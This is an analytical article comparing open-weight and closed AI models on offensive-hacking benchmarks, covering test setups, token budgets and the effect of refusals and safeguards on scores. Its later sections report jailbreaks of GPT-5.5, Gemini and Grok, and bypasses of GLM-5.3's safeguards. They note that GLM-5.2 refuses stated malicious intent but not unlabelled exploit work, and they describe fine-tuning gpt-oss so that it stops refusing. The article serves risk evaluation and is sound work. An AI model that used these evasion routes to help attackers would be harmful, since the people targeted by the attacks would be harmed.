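| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved, 2 hours / 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
| Mythos 5 | closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 / 293 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 / 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 / 120 |
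| GLM-5.2 | open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |

The card lists the Mythos 5 figures under Fable 5, Anthropic's public model of the same class, which passes some requests to a weaker model. These figures match the scores OpenAI had published for Mythos 5 on CyberGym and ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, which is too small a margin to mean much. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, so the standard error of a score near 84% is about 0.9 points. Z.ai's table also leaves out GPT-5.5-Cyber, a closed model available only to approved defenders. OpenAI had reported a score of 85.6% for that model in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

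Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym at its highest reasoning setting with no time limit, whereas Wang and colleagues had stopped most agents after 100 steps in 2025. Z.ai also made the test stricter by removing the projects' version histories, which could have revealed the fixes, and blocking all but a few websites.

A model may still remember fixes from its training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Four models did about equally well on both groups. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the check no longer works for models with later training data. Z.ai has not said when GLM-5.3's training data ends, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 used remembered code to answer questions about flaws.

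On ExploitGym, Z.ai set time limits of two and six hours. Because a model's speed depends partly on the servers it runs on, Z.ai adjusted each model's running time to a typical speed for that model, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, then added the time spent on tools. In two hours without using tools, GLM-5.3 would produce about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 288,000.

This method favours fast models. At 40 tokens per second, Kimi K3 would need nearly six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 could in two. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two. GLM-5.3 therefore solved one and a half times as many tasks with roughly the same amount of text, compared with three times as many in the two-hour scores. The Batch's article lists GLM-5.3 at 90 tokens per second, and using that speed would have cut the model's token allowance by about a fifth.

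### Gains from further training

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its gains, including the rise from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, came from further training alone. Z.ai averaged three attempts per task on this test, each limited to 600 turns and ten hours. The test has only 74 tasks, but a gain of almost 24 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

According to The Batch's article, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with the same recipe as GLM-5.2 but on a larger and more varied set of practice environments, simulated workspaces where the model earns a reward for completing a task. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3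 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that some exercises took days to complete. Z.ai also split the records of long attempts into shorter segments so that the model could learn from them.

GLM-5.3's gains in hacking were only partly "emergent", the word its model card uses. Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. The gains extended surprisingly far into building exploits, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores.

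DeepSeek reported a similar jump in August. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, lists the final version of V4 Pro at 83.3% on CyberGym, up from 52.7% for the April preview, which had the same architecture. DeepSeek did not report a CyberGym score in April, although the test was available. A score of 52.7% would have stood out among the near-ties with Opus 4.6, which scored 66.6% in Z.ai's tests that spring.

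### A near-tie on CyberGym and a wide gap on ExploitBench

A model succeeds on CyberGym by making a program crash. On ExploitBench, a crash earns only the lowest flags, which every model in the first tests could reach, and the higher flags require exploiting the flaw. Two models that are equally good at causing crashes can therefore get the same score on CyberGym but very different scores on ExploitBench.

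ExploitGym supports this explanation. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, so the gap between models can't come from differences in their ability to cause crashes. Mythos 5 still solved 181 tasks in two hours, while GLM-5.3 solved only 105.

CyberGym no longer separates strong models well. The six models in Z.ai's table score within about seven points of one another on CyberGym, but their ExploitBench scores range from 24% to 78%. Kimi K3 is two points ahead of Opus 4.8 on CyberGym and eight behind on ExploitBench. Similarly, Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5% on CyberGym but solved only 14 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, according to Z.ai.

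Z.ai's training probably helped more on CyberGym as well, since the practice tasks rewarded the model for finding flaws. The score rose only seven points, but GLM-5.2 already scored 77.2%, which left little room for improvement.

CyberGym doesn't penalise false alarms either, because an agent can keep submitting inputs until one works. it-daily's *New AI Model* reports that the Belgian company Aikido Security found the August version of V4 Pro better at detecting flaws than any other model it tested, including Anthropic's Opus 5. In some cases, though, many of the flaws V4 Pro reported were not real, so a security team would have to check every one.

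### What self-reports are good for

The scores that developers publish have mostly held up when outsiders repeated the tests. Terminal-Bench's developers measured GLM-5.2 at 5.1% on version 3.0, slightly above Z.ai's figure. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 61%, higher than the 54.4% that Z.ai claimed, and both counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. V4 Pro had the largest drop among these cases, seven points on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI's scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers'. Omissions can distort the picture more than errors in the published scores.

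Self-reports are most useful for comparing successive models from one developer, as long as the developer tested them the same way. Z.ai's reports showed in August that GLM-5.3 had improved sharply at building exploits, a month before CAISI's results. Self-reports are also more believable when they go against the developer's interest. For example, Z.ai had no commercial reason to exaggerate how far its model trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which it reported as 24 points.

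Developers' benchmark tables are much less reliable for ranking models from different developers, because they often mix scores from different test setups. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI reported 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, three points lower than in Z.ai's table. OpenAI's table also listed Mythos Preview at 74.2%, while CAISI measured 57.2%. That 17-point difference is nearly three-quarters of the gap Z.ai reported between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

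## How test setup changes the scores

Setup alone can produce a 17-point difference between two measurements of the same model. The score depends on the scaffold and prompt, the budget, the way the tester runs the model, and whether the model saw the tasks in training. These factors change the gap between open-weight and closed models only when they raise or lower one group's scores more than the other's.

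### Scaffold and prompt

The scaffold can change which of two models looks stronger. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scaffolds on the same ten flaws from CyberGym. The agent got the program's source code and an entry point but no description of the flaw, and had two hours to make the program crash. In OpenCode, a general coding agent, V4 Pro succeeded on all ten tasks, and the ten runs cost $8.58 in total. It succeeded on five in the scaffold that comes with the Cybench tests, for $49.34, and on five in EnIGMA, a scaffold built for security work, for $21.06.

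GPT-5.5 succeeded on eight of the ten in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. V4 Pro was therefore ahead of GPT-5.5 in one scaffold and behind it in the other two. Lu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 in OpenCode, so the result doesn't show which model is better when both use the same scaffold.

Cybench's scaffold and EnIGMA may have hurt V4 Pro by cutting off older parts of the record, possibly making the model repeat work. The sample is small, with one attempt per task. If OpenCode and EnIGMA were equally good, all five tasks on which they differed would favour the same scaffold by chance about one time in 16.

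Scaffolds also affect scores on software tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" means scaffold) reports that changing only the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11. It adds that research papers often present gains of two to four points as real progress.

Newer open-weight models' scores may depend less on the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a third open-weight model, Inkling, on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, which offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three. Under a fixed token budget, though, higher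 token use can lower scores, because a scaffold that doubles a model's token use has the same effect as halving its budget.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the scaffold. For its mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that only tells the model how to format its answer. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three tests with this prompt, close to the best closed models. Its scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, which would have made it look roughly level with GPT-5.4 mini. The prompt probably matters less on hacking tests, which check what an agent achieved, not how it words an answer.

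Both government institutes use the same simple scaffold for every model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task make models look weaker than they are. AISI accepts this so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle. The scores are therefore a weaker guide to what an attacker with better tools could do. Booz Allen's report likewise warns that judging a model without its scaffold and tools understates the risk.

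### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Larger budgets raise scores on hacking tasks, even well beyond the usual limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

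Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the score. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling.

Long tasks need the most tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and it would need billions for a week of work. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

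AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on its simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that rerunning GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its estimated 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

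Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI estimated the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The newest models that lead at hacking are closed, so tests with a small budget understate their lead.

More tokens don't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes an anonymised "Model E" that regularly hit its token limit on Cybench but gained almost nothing from a much larger one. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag tasks and found that models using more tokens did not reliably do better. That result compares different models, and a weak model can use many tokens without making progress, so it doesn't contradict AISI's result, which came from giving the same model smaller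 and larger budgets.

A score that does not rise much with a larger budget may reflect only the limit that the testers set. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished attempts at Cybench tasks to calculate how each model would have scored with a smaller budget. Success rates generally rose with the budget, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's barely changed. The testers had capped V4 Pro at a low limit, so there were no long attempts that could show a gain.

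A budget set in dollars can also lower the score of a model with expensive tokens. Shi and colleagues allowed $10 and 90 minutes for each task in their find-and-fix benchmark, CyberGym-E2E. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% of tasks under those limits, and GPT-5.4 on 65.9%. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%, so most of the difference between the two closed models came from the price of Opus 4.6's tokens.

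A cost limit hurts expensive models, most of which are closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.28 per task on UK AISI's short exercises, would rarely reach a $10 limit. A token limit hurts models that write a lot, and a time limit hurts slow ones.

Testers can also raise a score by allowing more attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with no outside help and eight hours on one high-end AI chip, for less than $36. The model started at 58% on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. The researchers tried five approaches, including more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts and further training. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best. It raised the success rate by more than 40%, which puts it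 above 81%.

That gain partly reflects a change in how the researchers counted success. The 58% is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, while the later figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts works. An attacker gets the same benefit only if the target can be reset after a failure, as it can when the attacker has a copy of the program. A real network may lock accounts or record the failed attempt.

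Repeating attempts also helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. Shi and colleagues found that when a model failed a task once, it overwhelmingly failed it again, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. When they gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed, its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. If V4 Pro repeats its mistakes in the same way, the 40 attempts it gets for the price of one by Opus 4.5 would help much less than 40 independent attempts.

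### How testers run the weights

Testers use a closed model through its developer's service, but they have to run an open-weight model themselves or pay a hosting company to run it. Mistakes in hosting a model usually lower its score, and they mainly affect open-weight models.

CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on its own cloud servers. It ran GLM-5.2 with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed but makes the weights less precise. It chose this version because Z.ai appears to use it for its own customers. To check for errors, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, GPQA Diamond (science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and got matching results.

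These checks can catch a badly configured model, but each question in both tests needs only a single answer, so they can't show whether the model still works properly after hundreds of turns with tools. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran into this problem when its scaffold lost most of GLM-5.3's reasoning between turns. The fault would not have shown up on a science quiz, where each question takes one turn. CAISI followed the developers' recommendation to keep the model's reasoning between turns, so this fault should not have affected its scores.

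Hosting companies can also differ in context length, the most text a model can process at once. When an agent's record outgrows that length, the scaffold has to shorten or drop older parts. Lu and colleagues suspect that this hurt V4 Pro. For its 50-million-token tests, AISI used a tool that condenses the record so the agent can keep going. CAISI used the context length the developers recommend.

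UK AISI ran the open-weight models it tested through companies other than their developers, and those companies may use different settings. Even so, AISI and CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. A serious fault in either institute's testing would probably have made their results differ.

Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, can also change its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Model E did worse at a higher temperature. CAISI used the temperature that each open-weight model's developer recommends.

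### Training on published tasks

A model can score higher on a public test if its training data included the tasks or their solutions. The size of this effect is hard to measure by comparison with a private test, such as CAISI's PortBench, because the private test may also be harder.

Shi and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing each model's success on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. With the $10 limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones, which is no measurable advantage on older flaws. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the older flaws and 13.0% of the newer ones. This difference could be chance, but it is too large to rule out an effect for that model.

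Another weakness of comparing flaws by date is that it would miss much of the help from remembered code that Irregular found in GLM-5.3's answers. A project's code is usually older than the discovery of its flaws, so a model may remember the code even when the flaw became public after its training. Shi and colleagues also tested only closed models, so their result is little evidence of how much open-weight developers train on public tasks.

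Private tasks are the best protection against this problem. AISI keeps its short hacking tasks private, so its estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 is less vulnerable than results from public tests such as ExploitBench or CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag challenges.

### Whether token limits hide open-weight models' ability

UK AISI expects its lack of model-specific tuning to lower open-weight models' scores only slightly. Token limits are a stronger objection because they put wordy models such as Kimi K3 at a disadvantage. AISI's limits count every token the model rereads, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record every turn would reach 100 million tokens after about 450 turns, and one that adds 2,000 would reach it after about 315. Kimi K3 might therefore have got further than step 17 on The Last Ones with a larger token budget.

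Kimi K3 doesn't use unusually many tokens for an open-weight model, at least on software tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, it used fewer tokens per solved task than GLM-5.3 in all three scaffolds. The typical failed run in that study contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the typical successful one, so an agent that runs out of tokens isn't necessarily close to succeeding.

AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how much a larger token budget could help Kimi K3. The largest gain AISI saw on its simulated networks was 59% more steps for ten times the budget. If Kimi K3 gained that much between 10 million and 100 million tokens, it would have gone from about step 11 to step 17. Another six steps would take it to about step 23 with a billion tokens. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps with 100 million, so on this estimate, ten times the tokens would close only about half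 the gap. Kimi K3 could gain more than any of the seven earlier models AISI tested, but the closed models would also do better with a billion tokens.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, ran models on a private test of ten simulated break-ins. The break-ins use flaws that Lebovic and colleagues had found themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Each model ran with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. GLM-5.1, then a few weeks old, beat Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6.

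Lebovic was answering a White House claim that distilled models (those trained on a stronger model's output) never match the original's full performance. The result places GLM models higher than government tests by UK AISI and CAISI do. Both found GLM-5.2, the newer model, only about level with Opus 4.6.

Because the flaws are private, developers could not have trained on them. But with only ten scenarios, the standard error of a score can reach about 16 points, and the scenarios may happen to suit one model. Refusals can also lower a closed model's score even when it has the skill to complete the task. Lebovic's test suggests a shorter lag than the government tests do, but it doesn't suggest that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1.

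Better setups also help closed models, which is the main weakness of the argument that the gap comes from poor elicitation. The table lists cases in which testers changed the setup but kept the same model:

| Model | Weights | What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | scaffold, ten CyberGym tasks | 50% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | reasoning settings, ExploitBench | 4% | 52% |
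| GLM-5.2 | open | reasoning settings, ExploitBench | 18% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | closed | scaffold, CyberGym-E2E | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | closed | scaffold, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | closed | no cost limit, CyberGym-E2E | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | closed | no cost limit, CyberGym-E2E | 37.9% | 62.6% |

The Sonnet 4.5 figures show how a scaffold can waste a budget. Shi and colleagues found that OpenHands, the weaker scaffold, often made the model read whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. The figure for Opus 4.5's gain on SWE-bench Pro comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which compared a standard scaffold with Claude Code.

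The rows can't show which group gains more, because the tests and the changes differ. Comparing the groups requires a study that makes the same change for both. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved the score of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15 points and that of the closed GPT-5 by up to 11. If both models switched from their worst scaffold to their best, Kimi K2 Thinking would gain only four points on GPT-5.

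AISI's rerun with 50 million tokens per task is better evidence for hacking. Each open-weight model still performed about as well as the closed model it had matched before, so both gained about the same amount. AISI's estimates of the lag therefore don't seem to depend much on the token budget. But a larger budget would probably widen the gap to the strongest closed models, since newer models gain more from extra tokens.

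AISI has not published the same check for Kimi K3, so a token limit may have lowered its results by a few steps or points. At about five points per doubling of tokens, as in AISI's example, a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same work would score about five points lower. That is enough to change the order of two models with similar scores, but it is far less than GPT-5.5's 31-point lead over GLM-5.2 on CAISI's challenges.

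Anyone can train an open-weight model further, an advantage that tests of the released weights leave out. Only the developer decides what further training a closed model can get. Wei and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 33 of its own successful attempts improved its results on tasks it had not practised. The model was small and the tasks were easy, so the study doesn't show how much further training would help GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 on a long attack.

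### Judging whether a comparison is fair

A comparison between an open-weight and a closed model is more trustworthy when:

- Both models ran in the same scaffold, or each ran in the one its developer recommends.
- The tester shows scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether either model was still improving when its budget ran out.
- The type of limit doesn't favour one model. Cost limits hurt expensive models, token limits hurt wordy ones and time limits hurt slow ones.
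- Both scores count attempts in the same way, either as an average or as the best of the same number.
- The tester reproduced some of the developer's scores for the open-weight model, preferably on a task with many turns.
- The tasks are private, or newer than both models' training data.
- The gap is larger than the margins of error and larger than the effect of a change in scaffold, which can exceed ten points.

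## Refusals and safeguards in the scores

On most hacking tests, an agent that declines a task scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, so its score understates its ability. A model that refuses a fifth of its attempts and succeeds on half of the others scores 40%. A tester who counts the refusals can correct for them by dividing the score by the share of attempts the model didn't refuse (40% ÷ 0.8 = 50%). This assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the others. If the model mostly refuses hard tasks, its ability lies between 40% and 50%.

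Refusals can come from training the model to decline harmful requests (a model-level safeguard) or from filters the developer runs around it that block a request or cut off an answer (a system-level safeguard). Closed models usually have both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, and UK AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily. Counting refusals as failures will therefore usually lower closed models' scores more than those of open-weight models.

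### Ability, access and misuse

An ability comparison measures the most each model can do with all refusals and filters removed. An access comparison tests each model as an ordinary user gets it. A misuse comparison compares an open-weight model with its refusals removed to a closed model with its safeguards on, because those are the versions an attacker can get.

Suppose a test has 100 equally hard tasks. With no refusals or filters, a closed model solves 70 and an open-weight model solves 50. The closed model's safeguards block 60 tasks, so its public version attempts the other 40 and solves 28. The released open-weight model refuses 10 tasks and solves 45 of the other 90.

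| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 70% | 50% | closed model leads by 20 points |
| Access | 28% | 45% | open-weight model leads by 17 points |
| Misuse | 28% | 50% | open-weight model leads by 22 points |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The 28% measures what customers can do with the closed model and is a poor measure of the model's skill. A tester who used it to estimate the lag would conclude that the open-weight model had overtaken the closed one.

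The misuse figures assume that the closed model's safeguards hold. Prompts written to get around safeguards are called jailbreaks. If a jailbreak made the closed model attempt half of the 60 blocked tasks, the model would solve another 21, for a total of 49. An attacker would then gain almost nothing by switching to the open-weight model.

### How testers deal with refusals

CAISI's hacking scores come close to measuring ability alone. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, but left model-level safeguards on in every model it tested. Any remaining refusals would have lowered the closed models' scores, so their true lead over GLM-5.2 may be slightly larger than the published one.

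DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks in UK AISI's tests, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times. If the retries replaced only the refused attempts, the model got no extra chances to solve a task, and the result is a fair estimate of its ability.

V4 Pro may also have refused some of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, which would make its estimated score of 32% too low. But refusals are unlikely to explain why it scored 14 points less than Opus 4.6. V4 Pro would have had to refuse about 30% of its attempts to lose that many points (32% ÷ 0.7 is about 46%), and AISI saw only occasional refusals.

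In its analysis, AISI doesn't say which safeguards were active on the closed models it tested. If filters lowered Opus 4.6's scores, the gap between it and GLM-5.2 would look smaller than it is. But CAISI also found the two models similar, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had a much bigger problem with refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish running its hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could have harmful or legitimate uses.

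If SaferAI had counted every refusal as a failure, GLM-5.2 would have appeared far more skilled than Opus 4.7. SaferAI instead placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, it must have based its placement of Opus 4.7 on something other than a complete run. The refusals are still useful for comparing access, because they show that an ordinary customer would have struggled to use Opus 4.7 for this kind of work.

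### What safeguards stopped on open-weight models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards directly with 30 single-message requests for help with attacks, sabotage or evading security software. Many security tasks serve both attackers and defenders, so CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each request. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed.

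The result was very different on ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. This time the closed models ran in their public configuration, with filters on. CAISI recorded how many of the 300 turns each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

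The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards react more to a stated intention than to the work itself. The exploit tasks involve work that would be just as useful to an attacker, but they don't describe it as an attack. This explanation also fits SaferAI's result, and it means refusals probably had very little effect on GLM-5.2's scores on hacking tests. An attacker can avoid the safeguards by not mentioning the purpose of a request.

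Refusals don't explain Kimi K3's weaknesses either. In their July tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. Its failure to achieve arbitrary code execution with any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws therefore reflects its ability under those test conditions.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said that for GLM-5.3 it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company said these measures could distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised security testing. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

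In Anthropic's evaluation of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. But Anthropic chose the techniques and has had years to defend Claude against common ones, so the result doesn't show how Claude would fare against an attack designed for it.

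The bypass rate matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 unmodified and less for a misuse comparison, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI likewise treats its results on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tried only prompts.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

Closed models' safeguards can also fail. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, and also when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

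While such a jailbreak works, comparing the models for misuse is much like comparing their abilities. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 31 points on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges. Unless the jailbreak made GPT-5.5 less capable, an attacker who had the jailbreak would have had little reason other than cost and privacy to choose GLM-5.2 for these tasks.

GPT-5.5 is not the only closed model that can be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for them. Developers of closed models can at least fix their safeguards when they learn of a jailbreak, and Anthropic invites security researchers to report any they find for Fable 5's hacking safeguards.

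### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after others modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers had usually reported only how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could in biology and hacking, and compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

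The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For hacking, they then trained the model further on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it access to a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

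The professional-level challenges were kept out of the training and reserved for the final test. The models were also tested on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The extra training raised gpt-oss's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any hacking test. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Both gpt-oss and o3 were therefore weak at long attacks, but the results don't show which was weaker.

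Removing gpt-oss's refusals didn't improve its hacking scores because the model had never refused any of the hacking tests. But it helped a great deal in biology. On one set of open-ended questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version modified not to refuse scored above the human experts.

The researchers also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, such as having the model pick the best of several possible next steps or learn from a stronger model's successful attempts. None added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

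Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches, which had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that training on 264 more challenges changed little.

The researchers listed several reasons their estimate might be too low. The training set was small and had no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffold was simple. The comparison was also less even because neither o3 nor the rival open-weight models got the same extra training. The researchers expected most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, which makes its failure to beat o3 more convincing.

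### What has changed since August 2025

Refusals distort comparisons with closed models much more now than when OpenAI ran its comparison with o3. OpenAI could use the ordinary public version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time, so users could get almost everything the model was capable of. A year later, SaferAI couldn't finish a benchmark on Opus 4.7. Repeating OpenAI's comparison with a current closed model might require the developer's help to switch off the filters.

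Further training has also mattered more than the gpt-oss study suggested, since it accounts for all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2. Z.ai started from a stronger model than gpt-oss and had its own staff and infrastructure, so an outsider might not be able to do the same with downloaded weights. But OpenAI's small gain from training on 264 challenges is no longer a safe estimate of how much a well-funded group could improve a model.

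Open-weight models are also much more capable now. In 2025, no model made any progress on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. In October 2026, AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk from gpt-oss to be small, partly because comparable open-weight models already existed. But they warned that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could take open-weight models to a dangerous level. Developers using their method can detect this only if they also measure each model against a fixed standard, as OpenAI did with its own risk scale.

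### Closed models with restricted access

Since April 2026, some of the strongest closed models have not been on general sale. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from commercial release. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work. Fasano and colleagues say the programme's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model.

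OpenAI also restricts its specialised hacking models to approved users. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the company had made one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. It beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A more permissive model should lose fewer points to refusals, so approved users get closer to its full ability than customers of a filtered public model do.

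Closed models therefore fall into two groups, public models with filters and restricted models for approved users. A comparison of ability should include both, but a comparison of what ordinary users can access should leave out the restricted models, and open-weight models may then look much closer to the lead.

The size of the gap depends on the test and on the filters. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, the restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, scored 76.5%. Leaving out Mythos 5 therefore hardly changes the gap. But if OpenAI's filters block much of this hacking work for ordinary customers, GLM-5.3 could be more useful to them than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite scoring 22 points lower.

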